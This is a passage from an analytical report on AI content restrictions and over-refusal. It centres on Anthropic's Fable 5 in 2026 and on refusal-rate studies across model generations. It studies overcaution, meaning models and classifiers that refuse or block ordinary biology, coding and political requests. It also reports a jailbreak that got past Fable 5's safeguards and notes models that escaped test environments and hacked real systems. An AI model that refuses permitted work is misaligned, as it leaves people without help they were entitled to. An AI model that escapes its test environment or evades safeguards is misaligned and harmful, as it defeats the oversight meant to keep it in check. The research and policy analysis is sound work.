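On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had used it to make the model identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the government's concern, and that many users had been complaining that the safeguards were too broad.

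Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of Anthropic's smaller models), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. This evidence suggests that the Amazon finding gave attackers almost nothing new, so H in the blocking rule was close to zero.

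Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, working closely with the government. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company didn't publish how much more often. Suppose one coding request in 100,000 uses the technique, and the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In a million requests, it would block about ten uses of the technique and flag about 1,000 harmless requests.

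The system then sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had reproduced the demonstration. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse some of the requests, but a filter that passes a request to another model with the same ability can't be preventing much harm.

The government could reply that it worried less about the demonstration itself than about a variation of the method that might reach something dangerous, and that on June 12 the model had been public for only three days. But later testing gave this worry little support. Anthropic said that the technique had reached only into the safety margin, and that government researchers who tested both the old and the new safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

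The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work done in between as ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and a large amount of computing power for testing. Meanwhile, according to DW, the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

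The order is poor evidence for a ratchet, because the government withdrew it in less than three weeks. But the new classifier stayed, as Higgs's account of crises would predict. The classifier is also the clearest case in Fable 5's history of a restriction better explained by the wish to avoid blame than by harm. The government could take the product off the market overnight if it saw too little blocking, whereas users who complained about too much could cancel their subscriptions.

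### A severity scale with a floor

The dispute had started partly because companies and officials had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

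Reviewers score a jailbreak on four things and add up the scores to get a level:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

If a jailbreak takes an attacker no further than existing tools, the scoring stops and the finding goes down as level 0.

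The appendix shows how a jailbreak's score can change even when the model's behavior stays the same. Its example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. When the flaw came to light in December 2021, on the draft's assumptions, no other tool could have found it, so the jailbreak would have been severe. Today the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores zero.

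Measuring danger against other available tools works against a ratchet, because a score falls automatically as those tools improve. But reviewers can also use their judgment to raise the calculated level, for example because a jailbreak is hard to fix or could combine with another one. They can't lower it, even if they all think it overstates the danger.

Suppose reviewers assess 100 jailbreaks, and the calculation puts 20 of them one level too low and 20 one level too high. If the reviewers spot every mistake, they will correct the 20 that are too low and leave the 20 that are too high. The average will then be a fifth of a level too high. This constant bias toward strictness is the mildest of the three ratchet claims. It doesn't grow over time, because reviewers score each new jailbreak from scratch.

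One argument for the floor is that a company that wants to avoid delaying a launch has a strong reason to argue its own scores down, and the floor prevents this. A fairer rule might let outside reviewers lower a score if they published their reasons.

A larger gap is that the draft covers how to respond to new jailbreaks but has no procedure for rescoring an old one and removing the filter it led to. Based on Anthropic's own tests, the technique Amazon reported in June would probably score zero for what it adds to existing tools. The scale might have helped Anthropic argue against the order, but it provides no way to remove the classifier that followed.

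### Loosening the biology filter

On August 7 Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then made new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

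Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, answer students' questions and help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work. It still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Patro's software for RNA data falls somewhere between the everyday questions and the blocked research.

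Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August it said the update cut biology-related fallbacks by that much across its products. In September it said the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the first description is right, a filter that used to block nearly every biology question would still block about one in seven, mostly ones that professionals ask. If the second is right, fallbacks on researchers' questions fell by much less than 85%.

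Being blocked also became less of a problem for users. By August, Fable 5 was sending biology questions to a newer model, Opus 5, instead of Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that Opus 5 answers questions on biology, chemistry and the life sciences itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those areas. Opus 5 also costs less per task than Fable 5.

Anthropic built the new cybersecurity classifier in less than three weeks in June, but took about two months after launch to narrow the biology filter. That difference fits the lag claim. Still, two months is short compared with the six months Google took to bring back pictures of people in Gemini, and Anthropic spent part of the two months on retraining and testing.

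### Letting Fable search for software flaws

The second loosening came on September 1 with Fable 5.1. Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filter. In the same announcement, it said the filter produced 60% fewer false positives. These measures differ because a filter can interrupt people less often by catching fewer attackers as well as by making fewer mistakes.

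Part of the drop came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do nearly the same thing in June. Within three months, Anthropic was openly offering the public much of what had led the government to shut the model off.

Writing exploits, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weak points) and searching compiled programs for flaws still went to less capable models. Defenders usually have their own source code, so someone who has only the compiled program is more likely to be an attacker. But some honest researchers study other companies' compiled software, and this rule restricts them too.

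The system card's test results support drawing the line between finding flaws and exploiting them. In one test on open-source software, the unfiltered model found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Opus 5 at 79.4%. Opus 5 was already public and allowed to search source code, so letting Fable 5.1 do the same gave attackers little they didn't have. But when given known flaws in Firefox, the unfiltered model wrote a full working exploit in 98.0% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5.

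One weakness in this reasoning is that Anthropic had set the baseline itself. Once it let Opus 5 search for flaws, letting Fable 5.1 do the same added almost no danger. A company could loosen its restrictions a long way by using each release to justify the next. The comparison is more reassuring when it also includes other companies' models, as the June tests did.

Anthropic also widened the safety margin in Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at hacking. A wider margin can come with fewer interruptions if the classifier is more accurate, because fewer harmless requests then fall near the boundary. Fable 5.1's filter still fired more often than Opus 5's. Whether Anthropic appeared to be tightening or loosening the filter therefore depended on whether one looked at the margin or the number of interruptions.

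Commercial pressure probably helped, since programmers notice when a tool stops working and can switch to another the same day. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). Anthropic was also widely expected to file for its stock-market listing that month.

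### Access for verified users

Anthropic also responded to over-blocking in 2026 with trusted access. It had already exempted some users from its classifiers in May 2025, after manually checking that their organizations were legitimate and kept information secure.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now loosens the cybersecurity filters for people who defend computer systems, and its Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the biology filters for researchers. In September the cyber program covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. By early December, security teams could also apply to use Mythos 5.1 and its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

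The biology program was slower to start. At the June launch, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join "in the coming weeks". By September 1, twelve weeks later, it had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government, and expected to open enrollment to other scientists soon. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of American organizations.

Verification suits dual-use work, where it is often hard to tell a request's purpose from its text. Knowing that a request comes from a verified user lowers p, the chance that it is harmful, without any change to the classifier. But verification favors people at established institutions. A graduate student in a country the program doesn't cover, or a hobbyist who looks for bugs in their spare time, is still subject to the public filter.

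Giving some users their own access may also make the public filter last longer. University labs and drug companies are the users best able to explain a restriction's drawbacks, and once they have their own access, they have less reason to press for a change that would help everyone else. So far there is no sign of this at Anthropic, which loosened both public filters while it was building the access programs.

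### Did the restrictions spread as critics predicted?

In June, Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, came closest to making a slippery-slope argument. Neyshabur imagined Claude turning away people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease, and wrote of having argued for eight months that "this was the direction things were heading". The table compares the restricted categories before Fable 5, at its launch and after the September update.

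| Category | Before Fable 5 | June 2026 | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Narrow set of questions related to bioweapons | Most questions | Mainly research and other dual-use work |
| Cybersecurity | No blocking filter on Opus 4.6 | Broad filter, widened again on June 30 | Searching source code allowed, exploits and penetration testing blocked |
| Distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its answers) | Anthropic identified large-scale attempts | Fallback for flagged requests | Fallback, plus stronger technical barriers |
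| Developing frontier language models | No announced limit | Hidden limit, then visible fallback | No announced change |

Neyshabur was right about the direction up to June 2026, since Anthropic's published filters had grown from a narrow set of bioweapons questions to four broad areas in about a year. Between June and early December, Anthropic announced no fifth area and narrowed two of the four. It removed none, and its biology and cybersecurity filters remained broader than on Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the version current in early December, confirms that the model still passes many queries in both fields to less capable models.

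The warning about medical research had partly come true on the day Neyshabur gave it, since Fable 5 was already turning away most biology questions. But this was because of the biology filter, which Anthropic had set up for separate reasons, and not the limit on AI development. By Anthropic's description, that limit should not have affected a cancer lab training a modest model of its own, unless the classifier made a mistake.

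It is harder to judge whether the early bioweapons filter led to the later ones. Anthropic called Fable 5's classifiers an extension of its previous work, so the first filter made the others easier to build, which is one of Volokh's mechanisms. But the models had also become much better at hacking and biology, which would have warranted some restriction anyway. If Anthropic had never developed classifiers, it would probably have kept Fable 5 from the public, as it had with Mythos Preview in April. For most users, then, the filters made the outcome less restrictive.

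In the two categories that haven't narrowed, distillation and frontier AI development, a false positive may hinder one of Anthropic's competitors, whereas in biology or cybersecurity it only loses Anthropic a customer's goodwill. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote in June that the hidden limits strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". His claim goes further than the evidence, because the limit on AI development affected so little traffic that few people would have complained about it anyway. But when a company benefits from its false positives, customers' complaints are a weak check, and outsiders have more reason to ask for proof that the restriction is needed.

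### The pause on new releases

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a much broader restriction. The company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and delayed some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his judgment that the existing classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models. Models already on sale, including Fable 5.2, stayed available.

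Anthropic was again withholding new models, as it had withheld Mythos Preview in April. This doesn't look like a ratchet, because the withheld models are more capable than the released ones, so the ideal level of restriction has probably risen too. Johnson notes that over the summer, models from several companies, including Anthropic, had escaped from their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Amodei doesn't favor stopping AI development in general, which he calls both infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

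Like Google's pause on Gemini's pictures of people, this pause has a condition for ending, but it also has a target date. Johnson reports that Anthropic's researchers have six more weeks to strengthen the safeguards, and that the company could extend the delay if their progress by January falls short. The condition is vague because Amodei's statement doesn't include a score that the classifiers must reach. Outsiders may still be able to tell whether Anthropic has met it. The company has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what its employees have, and they could report on the classifiers if their agreements allow it.

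Anthropic has a much stronger commercial reason to end this pause than to narrow a filter on a model it already sells, because it earns nothing from a model it hasn't released. That should speed up work on the classifiers, but it doesn't guarantee they will be accurate. The quickest way to make a weak classifier safe enough is to widen its safety margin by blocking more requests. Anthropic did this to release Fable 5 in June, with almost all of biology blocked.

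## Refusal rates across successive models

Most of the restrictions described so far became public because a company announced them or users complained. Another way to look for a ratchet is to send the same harmless requests to a model and its successors and count the refusals. If restrictions only accumulated, the count would rise with new versions and almost never fall. Researchers have done this for several model families and found both increases and decreases.

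### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate alone shows little about over-refusal, because models should refuse some requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on both harmless and harmful prompts. Models that refused more harmless prompts were no less likely to give unsafe answers to harmful ones (correlation −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless prompts in one test and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the harmful ones.

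Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. XSTest, an early set, has 250 of them. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six recent models on ten public test sets. They refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, so XSTest can still detect tightening but has little room to show further loosening. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, the same models refused between 15% and 45%.

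Those rates cover only refusals that the model wrote itself. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 prompts labeled harmless, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2%, and Anthropic's classifier blocked another 17.4% before the model could finish an answer. The classifier accounted for 73.7% of the over-refusals. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 19.3%, so Opus 5 is much more permissive by its own refusals but stricter when the classifier's blocks bring its total to 23.6%. Comparisons between versions have the same problem, because a company that moved a restriction out of training and into a classifier would seem to have loosened it.

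Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. Many use software that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". By that method, GPT-5 mini refused 32.8% of Jordan's prompts, but the rate was 20.9% when two AI judges read its answers, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. For Opus 5, the software missed some refusals, finding a rate of 7.0% where the judges found 11.5%. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that newer OpenAI and Anthropic models apologize less when they refuse. A study that counts apologies could therefore find fewer refusals when only the wording had changed.

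### Three versions of Claude on the same biology prompts

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison between versions in *RefusalBench*. In May 2026 they sent 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, five times each. The prompts form 47 sets of three, and within a set the task stays the same while the target becomes more dangerous. One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to another protein. In the benign version the target is EGFR, an ordinary human protein. In the borderline version it comes from the tuberculosis bacterium, and in the dual-use version it is a bacterial toxin whose possession the US government controls. If a model refuses only the dual-use version, the target must be the reason.

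The table gives the refusal rate in each tier for five of the models. The last column measures how well each model distinguished between tiers.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
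| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.038 |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had statistically indistinguishable refusal rates. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered in most trials, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Of those 23, 21 were in the benign tier.

Youden's J is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. On a test with 100 of each, a model that refuses 90 of the dangerous requests and 10 of the harmless ones scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A model that refuses all 200 scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does a model that answers all 200. Weidener and colleagues counted the dual-use prompts as dangerous. Opus 4.6 already refused all of them, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that share, and its score fell by about two-thirds because it refused more benign prompts.

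J is a questionable way to rank companies, though, because it weights both error rates equally. Suppose a harmful answer does 10,000 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal, and 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, Grok 4.20 would answer 183 harmful ones and refuse about 30,000 harmless ones, doing as much damage as about 1.86 million wrongful refusals. Opus 4.7 has a much lower J but would do less than half as much damage, because it would answer no harmful requests and refuse about 765,000 harmless ones. If only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, Grok would do less damage, equivalent to about 213,000 wrongful refusals compared with 766,000 for Opus.

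Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both refused all the dual-use prompts, but 4.7 refused far more of the benign ones, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on these weights. Opus 4.7 could be the better model only if refusing the two borderline prompts it newly refused prevented something serious, and both of those prompts asked for data-analysis scripts.

It's also doubtful that a model should refuse every dual-use prompt. A researcher developing an antidote or a diagnostic test would want a protein that binds to the toxin. Weidener and colleagues wrote a separate set of 15 prompts with an openly harmful aim and no defensive or medical purpose. Grok 4.20 and all the Claude models refused every one of these in every trial, so the results on this set don't show that Claude's extra strictness stopped anything dangerous.

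Anthropic could reply that a wider safety margin makes a filter harder to trick. RefusalBench contained no jailbreaks, so it couldn't have measured that benefit. Weidener and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings had made the model overcautious. A filter fits their data better, since safety policy was the stated reason for 99.8% of the Claude refusals, apparently in a few stock forms. If the cause was a filter, Anthropic could have loosened it without retraining the model.

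These results also show that people who design proteins already faced heavy blocking before June. A month before Fable 5's launch, even Opus 4.5 was refusing a third of design tasks that involved ordinary human proteins, although Anthropic described the biology filters it used before Fable 5 as narrow.

### What later Claude models refused

By August 2026, Anthropic had probably loosened its restrictions on biology again. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested models on understanding and modifying real laboratory protocols, and Opus 5 refused none of 1,490 requests. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% of them, so the tasks could trigger refusals. In May, the Claude models had refused a quarter of RefusalBench's benign prompts about designing protocols. The two sets of prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that Anthropic loosened its restrictions, but it fits with the cut in Fable 5's biology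 fallbacks that same month.

A later version began refusing requests unrelated to biology. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between a sure reward and a gamble. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused, but Opus 5.5's safety filter blocked so many of the choices that the researchers had to leave the model out of their analysis. In one task, the filter blocked 89% of requests when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure reward came first.

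The restriction on gambles according to word order was probably a side effect of retraining the filter, since it's hard to imagine that anyone at Anthropic wanted it. Restrictions can evidently grow even when nobody is weighing the blame they might get for loosening them. This one may also be slow to go away, because the refusals came with no explanation and the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered them.

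### Open-weight models moved both ways

Meta's Llama models show the largest fall in false refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open-weight models to take on a persona, such as a Black or a Muslim person, and rate how offensive a text was. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 77% of the time, Llama 3 23%, Llama 3.1 6%, and the larger of two small Llama 3.2 models 0.1%. Refusals also fell in Alibaba's Qwen models, from 17% to zero between the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2.5.

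By contrast, refusals rose between Google's Gemma models, from 0.2% of these requests for the first 7-billion-parameter Gemma to 13% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases, so all of these figures are approximate. But a change in how models phrase refusals is unlikely to account for a fall of 70 percentage points.

Al Hasan and Biswas tested two of the same Llama models on different prompts and found a slight increase in refusals. On harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of text about demographic groups, the refusal rate rose from 6.6% in Llama 2 to 8.6% in Llama 3.1. They concluded that each model family's refusal behavior stays fairly stable across generations.

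That conclusion seems too broad, given how far the same models' refusal rates fell on the other task. Llama 2 was extremely reluctant to rate offensive text, so Meta had much more room to loosen there than on ToxiGen. Both results can be right, so a model family has no single level of strictness, and any claim that "Llama got looser" needs to specify the task.

### GPT models since 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4 directly answered 21% of sensitive questions in March 2023 and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%.

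*RAW* (2026) follows GPT-4 for longer, using real conversations. Among the riskiest tenth of prompts, the March 2023 version refused 11%, the November 2023 version 42% and the January 2024 version 26%. The refusal rate thus rose sharply and then fell by about half of that increase. The lag claim predicts this kind of reversal, and a true ratchet would rule it out. But each version answered different users' prompts, so the figures may partly reflect changes in what people asked. The riskiest tenth must also include some requests that a model should refuse.

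*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared two generations of models from four companies on the same 726 prompts. GPT-5 gave fewer flat refusals than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.5, but a newer Qwen model gave more than its predecessor.

Professional testers wrote all 726 prompts to draw out harmful answers about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behavior, so the fall in refusals does not count as a fall in over-refusal. Harmful answers became more common in both the GPT and the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave them to fewer than 3% of the prompts and Sonnet 4.5 to about 20%, but elsewhere Ford and colleagues put the overall increase for Claude at only 10 percentage points, so its size is uncertain. The study is evidence that strictness can fall from one generation to the next, but part of that fall consisted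 of more false negatives.

Medicine is a better place to look for over-refusal, since most health questions are harmless. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to several models in nine languages. Out of 3,600 answers each, GPT-4o refused about 16 times (0.44%) and GPT-5.4 about twice (0.06%). Of GPT-4o's refusals, 14 were in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-4o's rate was already so low that later OpenAI models had almost no outright over-refusal left to reduce on these questions.

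A fall in outright refusals can also hide a rise in partial ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro directly refused only 6% of RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, but it gave incomplete, hedged answers to another 64%. If a company trained a model to leave out the sensitive part of an answer instead of refusing outright, its restrictions would appear looser, but very little would change for users who needed that part.

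### Political and social subjects

Repeated testing can catch changes that companies don't announce. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tested models every two weeks in summer 2025 by asking them to repeat text from Wikipedia articles on 421 subjects. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The drop is consistent with what OpenAI had said about GPT-5, but part of it may be unrelated to sensitive subjects, since 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals in the first round cited the length of the text.

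Refusals rose on two subjects while the overall rate was falling. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusals of articles about Israel's image in the world rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5's refusals of articles on abortion rose from zero to 20% in early September, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills. Dai and colleagues suggest that outside events may have influenced OpenAI. But they collected at most about ten articles per subject, so the rise on Israel could represent only two to four articles. Their published results end in September, too early to show whether the refusals lasted.

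Newer models sometimes drop refusals that people might have wanted to keep. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a claim that ethnic groups have genetic interests that migration threatens. On Anthropic's website, Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times. Opus 4.6 never refused and rated the claim 15 out of 100. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 9 of 40 attempts, and its successor refused in none of 20.

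Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response, because any score puts pseudoscience on the same scale as science. That worry is reasonable for a score of 70, which some versions of Grok gave. A score of 15 seems at least as useful as a refusal, since it indicates that scientists reject the claim.

The largest study of political refusals, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), covers only one point in time. The Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, collected 13,524 responses in March 2026 from ten models made by six companies, including Meta. Some prompts asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about a leader or government. The models refused 14% of these requests when they concerned Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain or the United States. They refused 34% when the requests concerned Cambodia, China,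 Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, all of which punish such criticism.

The Oversight Board sent its requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, so Thai or Saudi law gave the models no reason to refuse. Some models cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but then wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles. The Board's *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Material Production Prompts Only* (2026) shows a consistent gap across models, so a single company's policy is an unlikely explanation. The Board couldn't determine the cause, which may be the training data, training to avoid endangering users that the models applied too broadly, or deliberate limits.

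If the training data caused this restriction, nobody chose it, and nobody would be blamed for keeping it. It could still last for years because no one at the company is responsible for reviewing it.

The Board can't say whether the gap has widened or narrowed, because it tested each model once. It also turned off the optional filters that Google and Microsoft supply with the models and didn't test any consumer apps. Its figures therefore wouldn't reflect a restriction that a company applies only in its own chatbot.

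### Which topics tightened, and what is missing

The clearest increase in refusals is in protein design, with Opus 4.7. Opus 5.5 also refused more often to make harmless choices between rewards. Refusals to rate offensive text rose with Gemma 2 but fell in Llama and Qwen models. OpenAI's models refused less often on social issues overall, though perhaps not on Israel or abortion. These decreases rule out a general ratchet across AI models, but one could still exist in a single subject.

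The evidence of loosening is weakest in biology, where fear of blame should be strongest. RefusalBench's May results stop at Opus 4.7, and the August evidence comes from different prompts. Running the original 141 prompts on Opus 5 and Fable 5.2, with their filters on, would settle whether Anthropic reversed the 21 benign refusals it had added.

For most commercial models, nobody has published results from the same prompts across more than two or three versions. Researchers often can't run the missing tests later, because companies retire old models and change current ones without renaming them. Results from developer interfaces also can't fully substitute for tests of the products people use. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim about ethnic groups every time on the website, but never when Scarso and colleagues used the developer interface.

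Even a long series of refusal rates would not measure how dangerous the answers would have been. None of these studies measured refusals and uplift together across successive versions, so they can't show whether a company is keeping up with the evidence or falling behind it.

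## Ways to test whether a restriction is still warranted

A refusal rate shows how strict a model is, but whether it should be that strict depends on how often the requests are harmful, how much harm an answer would add, and how much harm a wrongful block does. All three change over time, so a company has to keep measuring them. It could do this in seven steps, starting the day it adopts the restriction. Companies and governments have tried most of these steps, though usually one at a time.

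### Write down what would end it

When a company adopts a restriction, it should record the harm it fears, the evidence for that fear, and what finding would lead it to lift the restriction. Anthropic came close to this when it said it expected Fable 5's cybersecurity filter to block exploit writing and penetration testing "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors", but it didn't say how good the controls would have to be. A company can check its wording by asking whether two outsiders with the same data would agree on whether the condition had been met. Recording the reason also makes it harder for a company to substitute a new one later, as Google could do with its limits on election answers.

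Going back to a rule to see whether it worked is called retrospective review. By 2016, presidents and Congress had been telling American agencies to do it for almost 40 years, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center found that agencies still hadn't made it routine. They started planning how to measure a rule's effects only after the rule was in force, when they might no longer be able to get the data. Few people pressed them to do better. Agencies don't like to admit mistakes, and a business that has already paid to comply may not want the agency to reconsider the rule.

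Reviews do find errors. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson (2000), compared forecasts with later results for 28 rules. The forecasts overestimated total costs for 14 rules and underestimated them for only 3. So a review can also support keeping a restriction, by showing that it costs less than people feared.

But requiring a review doesn't make it useful. *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), a US Government Accountability Office report on nine agencies' reviews of their regulations, found that reviews required by law usually led to no change. Reviews that agencies chose to do led to changes more often, probably because officials picked rules they already knew were causing trouble.

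### Set an expiry date and name who must renew

Studies of American states suggest that expiry dates can reduce the number of rules, but not that they remove the right ones. An AI company could have a restriction expire at its next major model release, when it has to retest its safeguards anyway.

The person who renews a restriction shouldn't be the one who runs it. Ellig and colleagues describe a regulatory agency as a monopoly supplier of information about its own rules, with the usual drawbacks of a monopoly. A safety team that writes a filter, measures it and decides whether to keep it has the same monopoly on information about the filter. Renewal can also become a formality, as it did in states that renewed all their rules in one bill. If 200 restrictions expire on the same day, a company will probably renew them all together, so it should spread out the expiry dates.

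Some governments have tried to force removals with a one-in-one-out policy, which requires an agency that adds a rule to remove another of similar cost. Britain adopted one in 2011, then raised the ratio to two out in 2013 and three in 2016. The policy's effect depended greatly on which costs were counted. The National Audit Office noted in *The Business Impact Target* (2016) that the government's target for cutting costs left out the National Living Wage, a large new cost for employers.

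Laura Jones's *Cutting Red Tape in Canada* (2015) describes how British Columbia counted every requirement in its rules in 2001, made ministries remove two for each one they added, and cut the total by more than a third in three years. A count doesn't show whether the discarded requirements were the useless ones.

A one-in-one-out rule, which requires removing an old restriction for each new one, is a poor fit for AI content restrictions. A new danger from a model's hacking skills doesn't make an old danger in biology smaller, and a company could comply on paper by merging two filters. It would be better to require anyone who proposes a new restriction to nominate an old one for testing. That would at least make people consider removing a restriction, an option they tend to overlook.

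Planned adaptive regulation, in which a regulator schedules a revision in advance and collects evidence for it in the meantime, is closer to what these restrictions need. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for examples among American health, safety and environmental rules and found few programs that worked this way.

The best-known scheduled review is in the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, with advice from independent scientists. In 1979 the agency loosened its smog limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million. Every later change has tightened that limit, mainly because studies found harm at lower levels. The agency often misses its deadlines, and environmental groups then sue to force a review. An AI company is under much less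 pressure to carry out a review it promised.

In *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener point out that a rule can also adjust automatically. A cybersecurity filter could, for instance, stop blocking any technique that three widely available models can already perform. Nobody would then have to approve the loosening and take the blame for it. But a formula can't account for dangers that nobody foresaw when writing it.

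### Compare the model with what people already have

A restriction can lose its purpose even if the model doesn't change, because the blocking rule counts only the harm the model adds. A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell would therefore have been severe in 2021 but scores zero today. Anthropic says it applies the same principle to its filter. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. It thinks letting Fable 5 find flaws that those models can also find does more good than harm, because defenders can then fix them.

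Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, compared its Beam model with 12 other open models on biology to decide whether to publish it (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). On a test of practical laboratory knowledge of dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13, but the next four were within a percentage point. All 13 did far better than the median human expert. Reflection AI concluded that publishing Beam would add no material risk.

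The trouble with this method is that the baseline moves with every release. Suppose each new open model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one before it, and every developer treats an increase of less than 10% as immaterial. After ten releases, the newest model is 63% more useful than the original baseline, although no developer recorded a material increase.

A fixed baseline avoids this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, suggests one in its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon, which compares against what a team could do if the best AI models were still those of 2023. But a restriction tied to 2023 will never expire, however common the knowledge becomes. A company could report both comparisons, using the moving baseline to show whether its own release matters and the fixed one to show how much all the releases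 together have changed the danger.

### Measure uplift in controlled trials

Researchers run uplift trials to find out whether people can use a model's answers, which test scores don't show. They typically give some people a model and others only the internet, then set both groups the same task.

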